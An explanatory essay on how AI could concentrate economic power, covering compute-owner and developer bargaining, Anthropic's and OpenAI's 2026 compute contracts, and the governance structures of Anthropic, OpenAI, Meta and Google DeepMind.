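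The first half of the argument describes something that has already begun, since AI developers train on work whose authors often receive nothing for it. The second half is much weaker because it depends on returns continuing to rise with size. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that the historical evidence on whether larger pools of capital earn more has been unsettled. They expect that AI will make larger pools earn more, but offer no data to support this. Competition could also prevent the profit from going to large investors. If twenty mining companies can read the survey and afford a mine, they will bid against each other for the site, and the landowner will get most of the gain.

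Pooling can also concentrate control over how capital is used without changing who owns it. If ten million people put equal amounts into one fund, each still owns a ten-millionth of it, but the fund's manager decides how to use all the money. This could happen well before full automation, and it would not show up in any measure of wealth inequality.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods could make their many workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop under full automation, because a robot factory gains nothing from having workers nearby. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with, except in a few places rich in the right natural resources.

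That would preserve the gap between countries. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, asks whether the gap could widen until one country produced more than 99 per cent of the world's output, which could give it overwhelming power even if it never attacked anyone. A country can't outgrow the rest in this way if all countries grow at the same constant rate. With growth of 30 per cent a year, a country that is one year ahead of an otherwise identical one always produces 1.3 times as much. But Davidson thinks growth may accelerate for a period after AGI arrives, and that ratio would then rise each year even if the lead stayed at one year.

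For example, suppose an economy takes eight years to double, then four, then two, then one, and so on. Two identical countries follow this path, one a year behind the other.

| Leader's years on the path | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1 | 52% |
| 8 | 2 | 1.8 | 53% |
| 15 | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| 15.9 | 160 | 14.5 | 92% |
| 15.99 | 1,600 | 15.8 | 99% |

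The lead barely matters for the first eight years, and nearly all the divergence comes at the end. No economy could follow this path all the way, because output would become infinite in year 16. If the leader ran short of land or energy in year 15, its growth would slow and the follower could catch up. The argument therefore depends on growth accelerating for long enough and on machines that can run an economy almost without people. It depends more heavily on full automation than the other routes to concentration discussed here.

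The follower could also shorten the gap by copying the leader. To stay at half the leader's size in this example, it would have to be one year behind when a year remains on the path, one month behind when a month remains, and so on. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* doubts this is possible, because people leak and steal secrets only at human speed. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if other countries didn't attack it or effectively cut off its trade.

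Forethought notes that Davidson's analysis, which it published, sets aside military intervention. Even so, Davidson concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it tried hard to. Its government would presumably have to stop its companies from selling their best machines abroad, even though each company could make a fortune from those sales.

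## How much power does a compute owner have over a developer that needs it?

An owner of compute may gain power over a developer just because the developer needs its chips and can't get others in time, even if the owner hasn't outgrown everyone else. How the cloud company uses that power matters to the savers behind the $10 billion data centre. A higher price makes them poorer, but if the company gets a say in how the chips are used, the chips could stop running medical research.

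### Splitting a gain of 100

Suppose a supplier's chips and a developer's models can together produce a gain of 100. What each side gets depends on its outside option, which is what it would get if the negotiation failed. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers will choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over their outside options. If the supplier's outside option is a and the developer's is b, this gives

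supplier's share = a + (100 − a − b)/2

developer's share = b + (100 − a − b)/2

Each side gets what it could have had elsewhere, and they split the rest equally. For example, if a deal is worth 100, the supplier could earn 60 from other customers, and the developer has no alternative, then the deal adds 40. The supplier gets 60 + 20 = 80 and the developer gets 20.

| Situation | Supplier could get elsewhere | Developer could get elsewhere | Supplier's share | Developer's share |
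|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips, no rival supplier | 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Scarce chips, and a rival supplier | 60 | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| Chips that suit few others, and a rival supplier | 20 | 30 | 45 | 55 |

The rival's offer is worth 15 to the developer even though the developer turns it down. If the chips then lose most of their value to other customers, the developer gains another 20. The developer's share is nearly three times as large in the last row as in the first, although its models are no better.

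Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky treated outside options differently in 1986. They argued that a threat to leave has no force if leaving would be worse than an even split. If neither side earns anything while they bargain, each gets 50 unless one of them could do better elsewhere. With scarce chips, the supplier would get 60, and the rival's offer of 30 would not help a developer that already gets 40. The split would then depend heavily on which side loses more while the talks continue. The owner of an idle chip loses some rent, but a developer whose models go offline may lose its customers permanently.

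### After the developer moves in

A developer's bargaining position often weakens after it chooses a supplier. Several suppliers may compete for its business at first, but once its engineers have fitted their software to one supplier's chips, switching would mean redoing much of that work. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change, from many possible partners to two that depend on each other, the "fundamental transformation".

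A supplier holds up a developer when it demands better terms after the developer has committed to it. Suppose a developer turns down a rival offer worth 30 because it expects to get 35 from its preferred supplier, and it spends 4 adapting its software to that supplier's chips. The software no longer runs on the rival's chips, so when the supplier reopens the negotiation, the developer gets only 20, or 16 after the cost of adapting. That is about half of the rival's offer. A developer that expects this will take the rival's offer, even though working with the preferred supplier would have produced more in total.

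A developer can also have power over a compute owner. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian pointed out in 1978 that an asset's owner can lose up to the difference between what its current customer pays and what the next-highest bidder would pay. If one developer rents a chip for $3 an hour and nobody else would pay more than $2, that developer can push the price down almost to $2 before the owner walks away.

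Their best-known example was Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. They argued that Fisher Body exploited its contract until General Motors bought the company in 1926. Ronald Coase later went through the records and concluded that no hold-up had taken place. So a contract that would permit a hold-up is weak evidence that anybody has attempted one.

### A chef on somebody else's yacht

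A long contract can prevent a hold-up, but no contract covers everything that might happen. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, and Hart and John Moore in 1990, based a theory of ownership on this gap. In their theory, owning an asset means having residual control rights, the right to decide about it in every case that contracts do not cover. Above all, the owner can refuse to let others use it. The ownership of the café managers' ovens in the previous section followed the same logic.

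Hart and Moore give the example of a chef who can spend 100 to prepare a service worth 240 to a tycoon, but only aboard a particular yacht. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains with him alone and gets half of the 240, which is more than the 100 he spends. If the skipper owns it, the chef has to bargain with both of them and gets only a third, or 80, so he doesn't prepare the service. Owning the yacht entitles the skipper to a share because the others need it, even though he sails no better than before.

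A developer that rents its compute is in much the same position as the chef. But the theory is mainly about human workers, who keep their skills when they leave. In 1994 the shareholders of the advertising company Saatchi & Saatchi forced out its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. Senior colleagues joined him at a new agency, and British Airways moved its business there. The shareholders still owned the old company, but it had lost a good part of what made it valuable.

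An AI model can't leave and work elsewhere as a human employee can, because it runs on the compute owner's chips. If the owner cuts off access, the model stops working until somebody who has a copy finds other chips for it. Somebody who owns machine workers therefore needs continuous access to compute, whereas an advertising agency can keep working without its office.

If a developer, its research staff and a compute owner all need one another to make any gains, and they split those gains equally, each gets a third. If machines replace the researchers, the developer and the compute owner get half each, and no group of employees can threaten to take its knowledge to a competitor.

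The compute owner may then do even better, because the same chips can run another developer's model, possibly by the next day. If the developer's model would earn 100 on those chips, the next-best model would earn the owner 90, and the developer has no other supplier, Nash's formula gives the owner 95. The developer gets 5, which is half of its model's lead over the next best.

However, models are easier to move than any human workforce. If several suppliers had suitable chips free, the developer could copy its models to another data centre, so its current supplier could charge little more than its costs. Machine labour therefore strengthens compute owners only while chips are scarcer than good models.

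### What Anthropic signed

Contracts from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of who has the better outside options now. Anthropic has disclosed the most, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to tell investors about its obligations. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) says the company reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases in its amended prospectus of 10 November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

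Press estimates had ranged from $518 billion for six partners, in a confidential draft seen by Reuters in September, to $807 billion, MarketWatch's own sum in October. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that the higher figure mixes fixed commitments with spending that may never happen. When the official total stood at $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion of it depended on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and permits, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). That total excluded $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects between 2028 and 2031.

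The largest agreements differ in how easily either side can end them:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How it can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | From November 2026 | Serious breach by Microsoft |
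| Broadcom-related leases | About $161 billion | Several years | Default by either side |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side, from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the three cloud companies minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," it wrote in the draft quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. But it owes the money only as the capacity arrives (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

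Such contracts are a standard protection against hold-up, although they look like a bad deal for the developer. A supplier that has promised capacity until 2033 can't threaten to end the agreement next spring. The protection is complete only if the contract fixes prices as well as total spending, since $121.3 billion buys less compute if Google can charge more for it. Anthropic lists among its risks that the compute it gets from suppliers might be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated".

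In return, Anthropic has taken on the risk that demand will fall. Its own customers can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that it could still pay its bills in a bad year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

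### Ninety days' notice

The SpaceX agreement is much closer to the situation that Williamson worried about. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but the agreements "may be terminated by either party upon 90 days' notice", according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026). The two companies have since extended the deal, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027.

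At that rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year. Its minimum spending with Google and Amazon averages about $28 billion a year combined, although it may well spend more. So SpaceX, one of Anthropic's largest sources of compute, is the one it could lose within three months.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel its agreement with Anthropic and offer a new one at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept (凤凰网, *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议*, 2026). Doubling the price would cost Anthropic another $37 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. The increase alone would take more than half of that revenue, and the full bill of about $74 billion would exceed it.

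Elon Musk replied that the clause works in both directions, because SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap. The clause does give both sides the same right to leave, but that right is worth much more to whichever side has alternatives. Musk seems to have understood this when he made the deal. He wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

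When demand outgrew its compute contracts in the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price than it pays under long agreements. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, this purchase turned a second-quarter profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss. New sites don't help much within ninety days. Anthropic reportedly has a $45 billion deal with the data-centre company Nscale, but the capacity should start to arrive only at the end of 2027, according to ITPro's *Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale*.

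If Anthropic lost SpaceX's chips, it might be able to keep its customers and revenue for a while by cutting research. In the first half of 2026, less than a third of its compute spending went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and its own use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. But a developer that stops improving its models may soon lose customers, so losing the chips could still reduce Anthropic's revenue later.

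Anthropic is also trying to improve its outside options. It has built software that spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and pays other companies to house, power and operate them.

The software should help whenever one of the other suppliers has spare capacity. The effect of Anthropic Direct is less obvious. Chips need a powered building, so separate contracts for the chips and the building can give a second company the power to stop the work. The strategy makes Anthropic more independent if it can replace the landlord or move the chips, but less independent if the site has the only spare grid connection in the area.

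### OpenAI and its suppliers

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, and after that had a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. Such a right weakens a customer's alternatives, because rivals have little reason to prepare offers that Microsoft can match. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft would give up the right, OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft would hold about 27 per cent of OpenAI.

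A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI would buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years. OpenAI now had two large suppliers instead of one, but it had committed to paying both. In 2025 it still paid Microsoft close to half of its $34 billion in total costs, according to reported accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

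These contracts make the suppliers vulnerable too. Microsoft reported in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of the $625 billion in commercial contracts it had signed but not yet fulfilled. Oracle's total was $455 billion in September 2025, so a $300 billion contract with OpenAI would make up about two thirds of it. If OpenAI couldn't pay, both suppliers would need other customers for many chips.

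SpaceX depends on its tenants even more in the short run. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company now makes more than half of its money this way. But a customer's share of revenue can exaggerate the customer's power. SpaceX would lose very little if Anthropic left during a shortage and another developer took the chips at the same price, but it might lose a third of its revenue if Anthropic left during a glut.

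The type of chip also matters. Google's TPUs work with a narrower range of software than Nvidia's processors, so they are harder to lease to another customer. In October 2026 Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must cover the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion. Its liability could reach about $43 billion, so it would have good reason to be patient if Anthropic had trouble paying.

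### Landlords with shares in the tenant

Many suppliers also own part of the developers they supply. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google held roughly 14 per cent of Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested billions, and several suppliers, including Broadcom, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. These stakes give suppliers a reason to avoid demanding harsh terms from the developer, but don't guarantee that they will.

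Google's 14 per cent stake in Anthropic gives it a strong reason to keep the company alive but only a weak reason to leave it with high profits. If Google charges Anthropic an extra $1 billion, it gains $1 billion as a supplier and loses about $140 million as a shareholder. If its charges bankrupted Anthropic, however, Google could lose its whole stake, which was worth about $140 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion.

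Anthropic's compute suppliers also sell its models. In the first half of 2026, 48 per cent of its revenue came through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. All three companies develop competing models, and Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that their interests "may not be fully aligned" with its own. A cloud company could put pressure on Anthropic by making Claude harder to buy, even without reducing its access to chips.

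### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI has recently used the same kind of power over a customer. Cursor is a code editor in which programmers can use models from several developers. After SpaceX bought it, OpenAI announced on 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. That would give Cursor 76 days' notice, two weeks less than Anthropic would get from SpaceX.

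OpenAI was refusing to sell rather than asking for a higher price, so this wasn't a hold-up. Before the acquisition, selling to Cursor only earned OpenAI money, but afterwards it could also help a company that trains competing models. If trading with Cursor produces a gain of 100 but strengthening the competitor costs OpenAI 120, no price can leave both sides better off than not trading.

Cursor's outside options were fairly good, since it could still offer other developers' models, including those of its new owner. A developer that lost most of its compute would have a much harder time. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all compete with the developers that rent their chips. They have mostly kept renting to them so far, but any of them might one day conclude that it loses more from a developer's success than it earns in rent.

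### Will suppliers take money or a say?

Suppose the cloud company wants the developer to move its chips from medicine to advertising. The change is worth 10 to the cloud company and would cost the developer and its savers 30. A powerful supplier could insist on the change, but it would gain more by letting the medical research continue and charging another 20 in rent. The developer would pay, because 20 is less than 30. If the change were worth 40 to the cloud company, the two would agree on it even if the developer had the stronger position, but the cloud company would have to pay the developer for it.

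When a compute owner and a developer can bargain freely and both have money to spend, the owner's power mostly lets it charge higher prices. The public terms of the contracts fit this, since suppliers have mainly negotiated for payments and shares in the profit. Amazon's shares in Anthropic, for example, carry no votes, and Amazon has no board seat and cannot hold more than 12 per cent of the company.

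This reasoning fails if the developer has no more money to offer. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in 1992 why investors in a company with little cash may want control to pass to them when it does badly. A developer in that position has to give up some control over its decisions. This is more likely to happen in a slump, when the developer owes tens of billions for chips that are no longer in demand. It probably won't happen at the height of a shortage, when customers are queuing for the developer's models. In a slump, suppliers would earn much less but could have far more influence over what the developer did with its remaining compute.

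It also fails if the supplier cares about something else more than money. In February 2026 Musk accused Anthropic of making an AI that was "misanthropic and evil", and told the company to fix it. Three months later SpaceX agreed to rent it a data centre, but Musk can still change his mind. The termination clause, as SpaceX describes it, requires no reason, so SpaceX doesn't need a special right to withdraw capacity over Anthropic's conduct. Other shareholders would also find it hard to stop Musk from giving up the rent, since he controls the outcome of shareholder votes, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

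Suppliers may affect a developer's objectives without asking for anything. Anthropic can pay for some of its leases by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes. The interest rate is 9 per cent. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom could convert the notes into shares at 85 per cent of the market price. On the full amount, the higher rate would cost Anthropic an extra $1.7 billion a year. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

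In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of compute bills due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines, so it could afford to disappoint its suppliers for a while. But if slowing down cost it many customers, it would have to pay more for its debt while earning less. The savers' developer could be in the same position, and drop a promising but unprofitable medical project because of the next payment on its chips, even if the cloud company never asked it to.

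## Do the owners of AI companies direct them?

A developer with no pressing bills could ignore the savers too. Its executives decide which jobs the chips run, and the savers own shares only through pension funds that may never hear about those decisions. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that large American companies already worked like this. The Pennsylvania Railroad's largest shareholder owned about a third of one per cent of the company. Berle and Means judged that managers who owned very little stock controlled 44 per cent of the 200 largest companies outside finance.

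Small owners have good reason to leave managers alone. Suppose a fund owns 0.01 per cent of a developer and suspects that a project will waste $1 billion. Stopping the project would save the fund $100,000. If investigating it and rallying the other shareholders would cost $500,000, the fund will keep quiet, even though the shareholders together would save 2,000 times that amount.

### Who pays for the founder's jet?

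Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed this problem in 1976. Suppose a founder would like a company jet that costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to her. While she owns the whole company, she won't buy it. If she sells 90 per cent of the shares, her share of the cost is only $1 million, so she buys it. But investors who expect this will pay $9 million less for their shares. The founder ends up $6 million worse off than if she could have convinced them that she wouldn't buy the jet, so she may welcome an auditor who would stop her. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as what owners spend on watching a manager, what the manager spends on reassuring them, and whatever the owners still lose.

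In 1983 Eugene Fama and Jensen explained why companies keep separating ownership from management despite these costs. People with money to risk often don't know how to run a company, and a pension fund can spread its risk over a thousand companies only because it doesn't have to run any of them. Fama and Jensen divided a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and checking the result. Managers can safely propose and carry out decisions with other people's money if a separate group, in most companies the board of directors, approves the decisions and checks the results.

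So the savers need a board that would refuse to move the chips from medicine to weapons, and a way to replace the board if it agreed to move them, but they don't need to schedule the chips themselves.

### Seven founders and a trust

Founders can keep control after selling most of a company by issuing dual-class shares, which give some holders more votes per share than others. In an early example described by Berle and Means, the bank Dillon, Read controlled Dodge Brothers, a carmaker with more than $130 million in assets, through voting shares that had cost the bank less than $2.25 million.

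Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, has five classes of shares. Financial Express sets out the rights that its prospectus gives each of them:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders, investment funds | 49.9% of general votes, at one per share | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes | No |
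| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, with a few legal exceptions | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders hold a majority of the general vote, which decides the other three seats. Holders of Class A shares therefore cannot elect any director against the founders and the trust, "regardless of how they vote", according to the prospectus quoted in Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Amazon and Google will together own 28.4 per cent of the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. They have no general votes, and their influence comes from supplying Anthropic's compute.

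In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) also traces the design to the New York Times, where a family trust's shares elect most of the directors. Unlike the Times family, which has a financial stake in the newspaper, Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, so that they can put its mission ahead of profit.

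Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, and not the other people affected, can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

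Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company, a listed company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Such companies are exempt from some rules on independent directors. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the independent trust's power over the board, and that it is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominations and governance committee. The committee seat gives her a say in who sits on the board that supervises her.

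The trust's majority on the board is also narrow. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), found that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October. That left six directors, who could split three to three, and under the rules in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. The trust also cannot dismiss Amodei directly. According to NDTV Profit, it acts only by choosing directors, who would have to dismiss him.

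### Do the founders own 9 per cent?

Some estimates put the seven founders' combined stake at about 9 per cent. The holdings after the offering that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists for each of them add up to 1.67 billion shares, worth $139 billion at the offer price of $83. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values the whole company at that price in two ways:

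$139 billion ÷ $1.1 trillion of shares outstanding = 12.6%

$139 billion ÷ $1.5 trillion fully diluted = 9.3%

The fully diluted figure also counts shares that don't exist yet, such as those employees can buy with their options. So 9 per cent is the right estimate of the founders' eventual share of the profits, but today they own 12 or 13 per cent of the company. A Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives about 10 per cent and nearly $150 billion, slightly more money than these holdings imply.

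The seven founders together have about 61 per cent of the general votes. Founder LLC has 50.1 per cent, and each founder's own Class A shares add another 1.6 per cent. Founder LLC decides by majority, so any four founders can direct its 50.1 per cent, although four founders own only about 7 per cent of the outstanding shares.

Ordinary dual-class shares would have made the control of Anthropic's founders less secure. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, she has a majority of the votes as long as she owns more than 9.1 per cent of the company. On the fully diluted count, Anthropic's founders would be barely above that threshold if every other share had a vote, and they have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity. The Class F share keeps its 50.1 per cent however many shares Anthropic issues. It also makes a hostile takeover nearly impossible,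 which removes another traditional threat to managers who serve shareholders badly.

A founder can lose her place in Founder LLC by leaving the company, selling too many shares or committing serious misconduct. If the remaining members can't reach a majority, their 50.1 per cent of the vote generally follows the votes of the Class A shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. With six founders left, a three-three split could let public shareholders decide. The special share starts to expire once fewer than three eligible members have remained for 90 days in a row, and Anthropic buys it back for nothing after another 450 days. Until then, if the same voting rule applied to a group of three, two people could control a majority of the votes in a company worth over a trillion dollars.

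### Can anyone overrule the trust?

After Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, on terms that Anthropic had not published. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried sees this power as a strength. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he describes a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of investors end the trust and remove its directors. He expects the trustees to avoid provoking investors into using it.

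In October, loops found no such switch in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent and supermajorities of other shareholders. The switch would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

The listing may have changed who can overrule the trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely for his newsletter, thezvi, concludes that the founders can do so if employees join them. The employees' Class E shares would fit this, since they carry votes only on special matters, depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity, and expire when the founders' share does. But neither Financial Express nor NDTV Profit mentions such a power in its account of the prospectus, and Mowshowitz's summary does not give the required majority. The claim is plausible,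 but its conditions remain unconfirmed. The trust would be much weaker if a few hundred loyal employees could meet the threshold than if nearly all employees had to agree.

If he is right, the switch no longer does what Fried liked about it, which was to protect investors from trustees who went too far. If founders and employees control it, it protects the company's managers from the body meant to supervise them and doesn't protect investors.

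The trust's members might not use their power to make AI safer even if nobody could overrule them. Kingston, a business ethics professor writing on a forum in mid-2026, counted three trustees: the global health leader Neil Buddy Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. He thought they had strong expertise in foreign policy and economic disruption, but less in the risk of losing control of AI systems.

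### Five days in November

OpenAI's board had more formal power in 2023 than Anthropic's trust has now. It governed the nonprofit that controlled the company and had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and its supplier of compute. Altman returned five days later, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

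Nobody disputed that OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Sam Altman, but the board lost because the employees and Microsoft could leave together. Researchers who resigned on their own would have needed months to find enough chips. Microsoft had chips and a licence to use OpenAI's existing models, but needed people who could build better ones. Together they could have carried on much as before, while the board would have been left with a company that had almost no staff. Maurice Saatchi's colleagues needed only their clients when they followed him out of his old advertising agency, but OpenAI's staff also needed a supplier of chips.

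The episode is weaker evidence on whether the board was right. The employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his departure put their valuable shares at risk. The directors also explained their decision poorly, and might have kept more of the staff if they had made a clearer public case. Fried points out that the directors most worried about safety are gone, along with several leading researchers who shared their concerns, while Altman is still there.

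After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers immediately asked whether the same thing could happen there, and its general counsel told them that it couldn't. But the trust's directors could in principle dismiss Dario Amodei, and Amazon and Google have the chips to take in people who left with him. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, Anthropic's employees could also side with the founders through a formal vote, without threatening to resign as OpenAI's staff did.

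If machines did most AI research, the staff would lose this leverage. The right to appoint directors would then matter more than it did in 2023, whether the directors wanted to start a dangerous project or slow one down.

### OpenAI's foundation and the tech founders

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint all of the corporation's directors and received about 26 per cent of its shares. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions about safety. On paper, the foundation has a stronger position than Anthropic's trust, which elects four of seven directors.

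Gioino reports that nearly every director of OpenAI's foundation also sits on the company's board. This goes against Fama and Jensen's advice, because people who approved a plan as company directors are unlikely to veto it as foundation directors. The foundation also has more money for charity when the company's shares rise, which gives it a financial reason not to block a profitable model. The Anthropic trust has no such stake. The foundation's one outside check comes from state attorneys general, who are not shareholders. They require it to focus on safety and security and could challenge it if it did not. Fried thinks OpenAI may ask them to loosen the 2025 agreement if its structure makes a public offering difficult.

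Meta has no foundation or trust. Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13.5 per cent of its shares in 2025, nearly all with ten votes each, so he had

(13.5 × 10) ÷ (13.5 × 10 + 86.5) = 61%

of the votes. He can replace the whole board, and no group of other shareholders can replace him. Elon Musk has similar control over SpaceX. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with Anthropic, where Dario Amodei must persuade at least three other founders to direct the special share. That is a real difference, though perhaps not a large one, since the seven have stayed together since leaving OpenAI.

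Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind's leaders direct its research, but Alphabet's executives decide how much money and how many chips it gets. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. People who buy Alphabet shares because of DeepMind can vote only on matters put to Alphabet's shareholders, and the two founders together can outvote them.

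### The missing 20 per cent

Shareholders vote on directors, and directors approve large contracts and annual budgets. Executives usually decide which teams get chips each week, which determines what an AI company works on.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be spent over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By the time of the report, Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had broken up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more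 to do.

The promise was smaller than many people assumed, because it applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units, and OpenAI's total then tripled every year. Two years later, the team's 20 units would have been only 2.2 per cent of the total, and even less if spread over four years. An executive could have kept the promise while assigning nearly all new chips to other work.

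It was also very hard to enforce. The researchers could complain or resign, but no contract entitled them to the chips. An outside investor could not check how many chips the researchers had received, and would probably have preferred to use them to earn money. The nonprofit board had the clearest duty to act, but its most sceptical directors had left after the crisis, and there is no public sign that their successors stepped in.

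Anthropic's prospectus gives an example of executives using this power in the other direction. The company has chosen not to develop image and video generators, to "direct our compute toward our research and safety priorities". That choice probably gives up some revenue, but it could also be ordinary business sense, since much of Anthropic's income comes from coding and a company short of chips has good reason to concentrate on what it does best. An outsider can't easily tell these two explanations apart.

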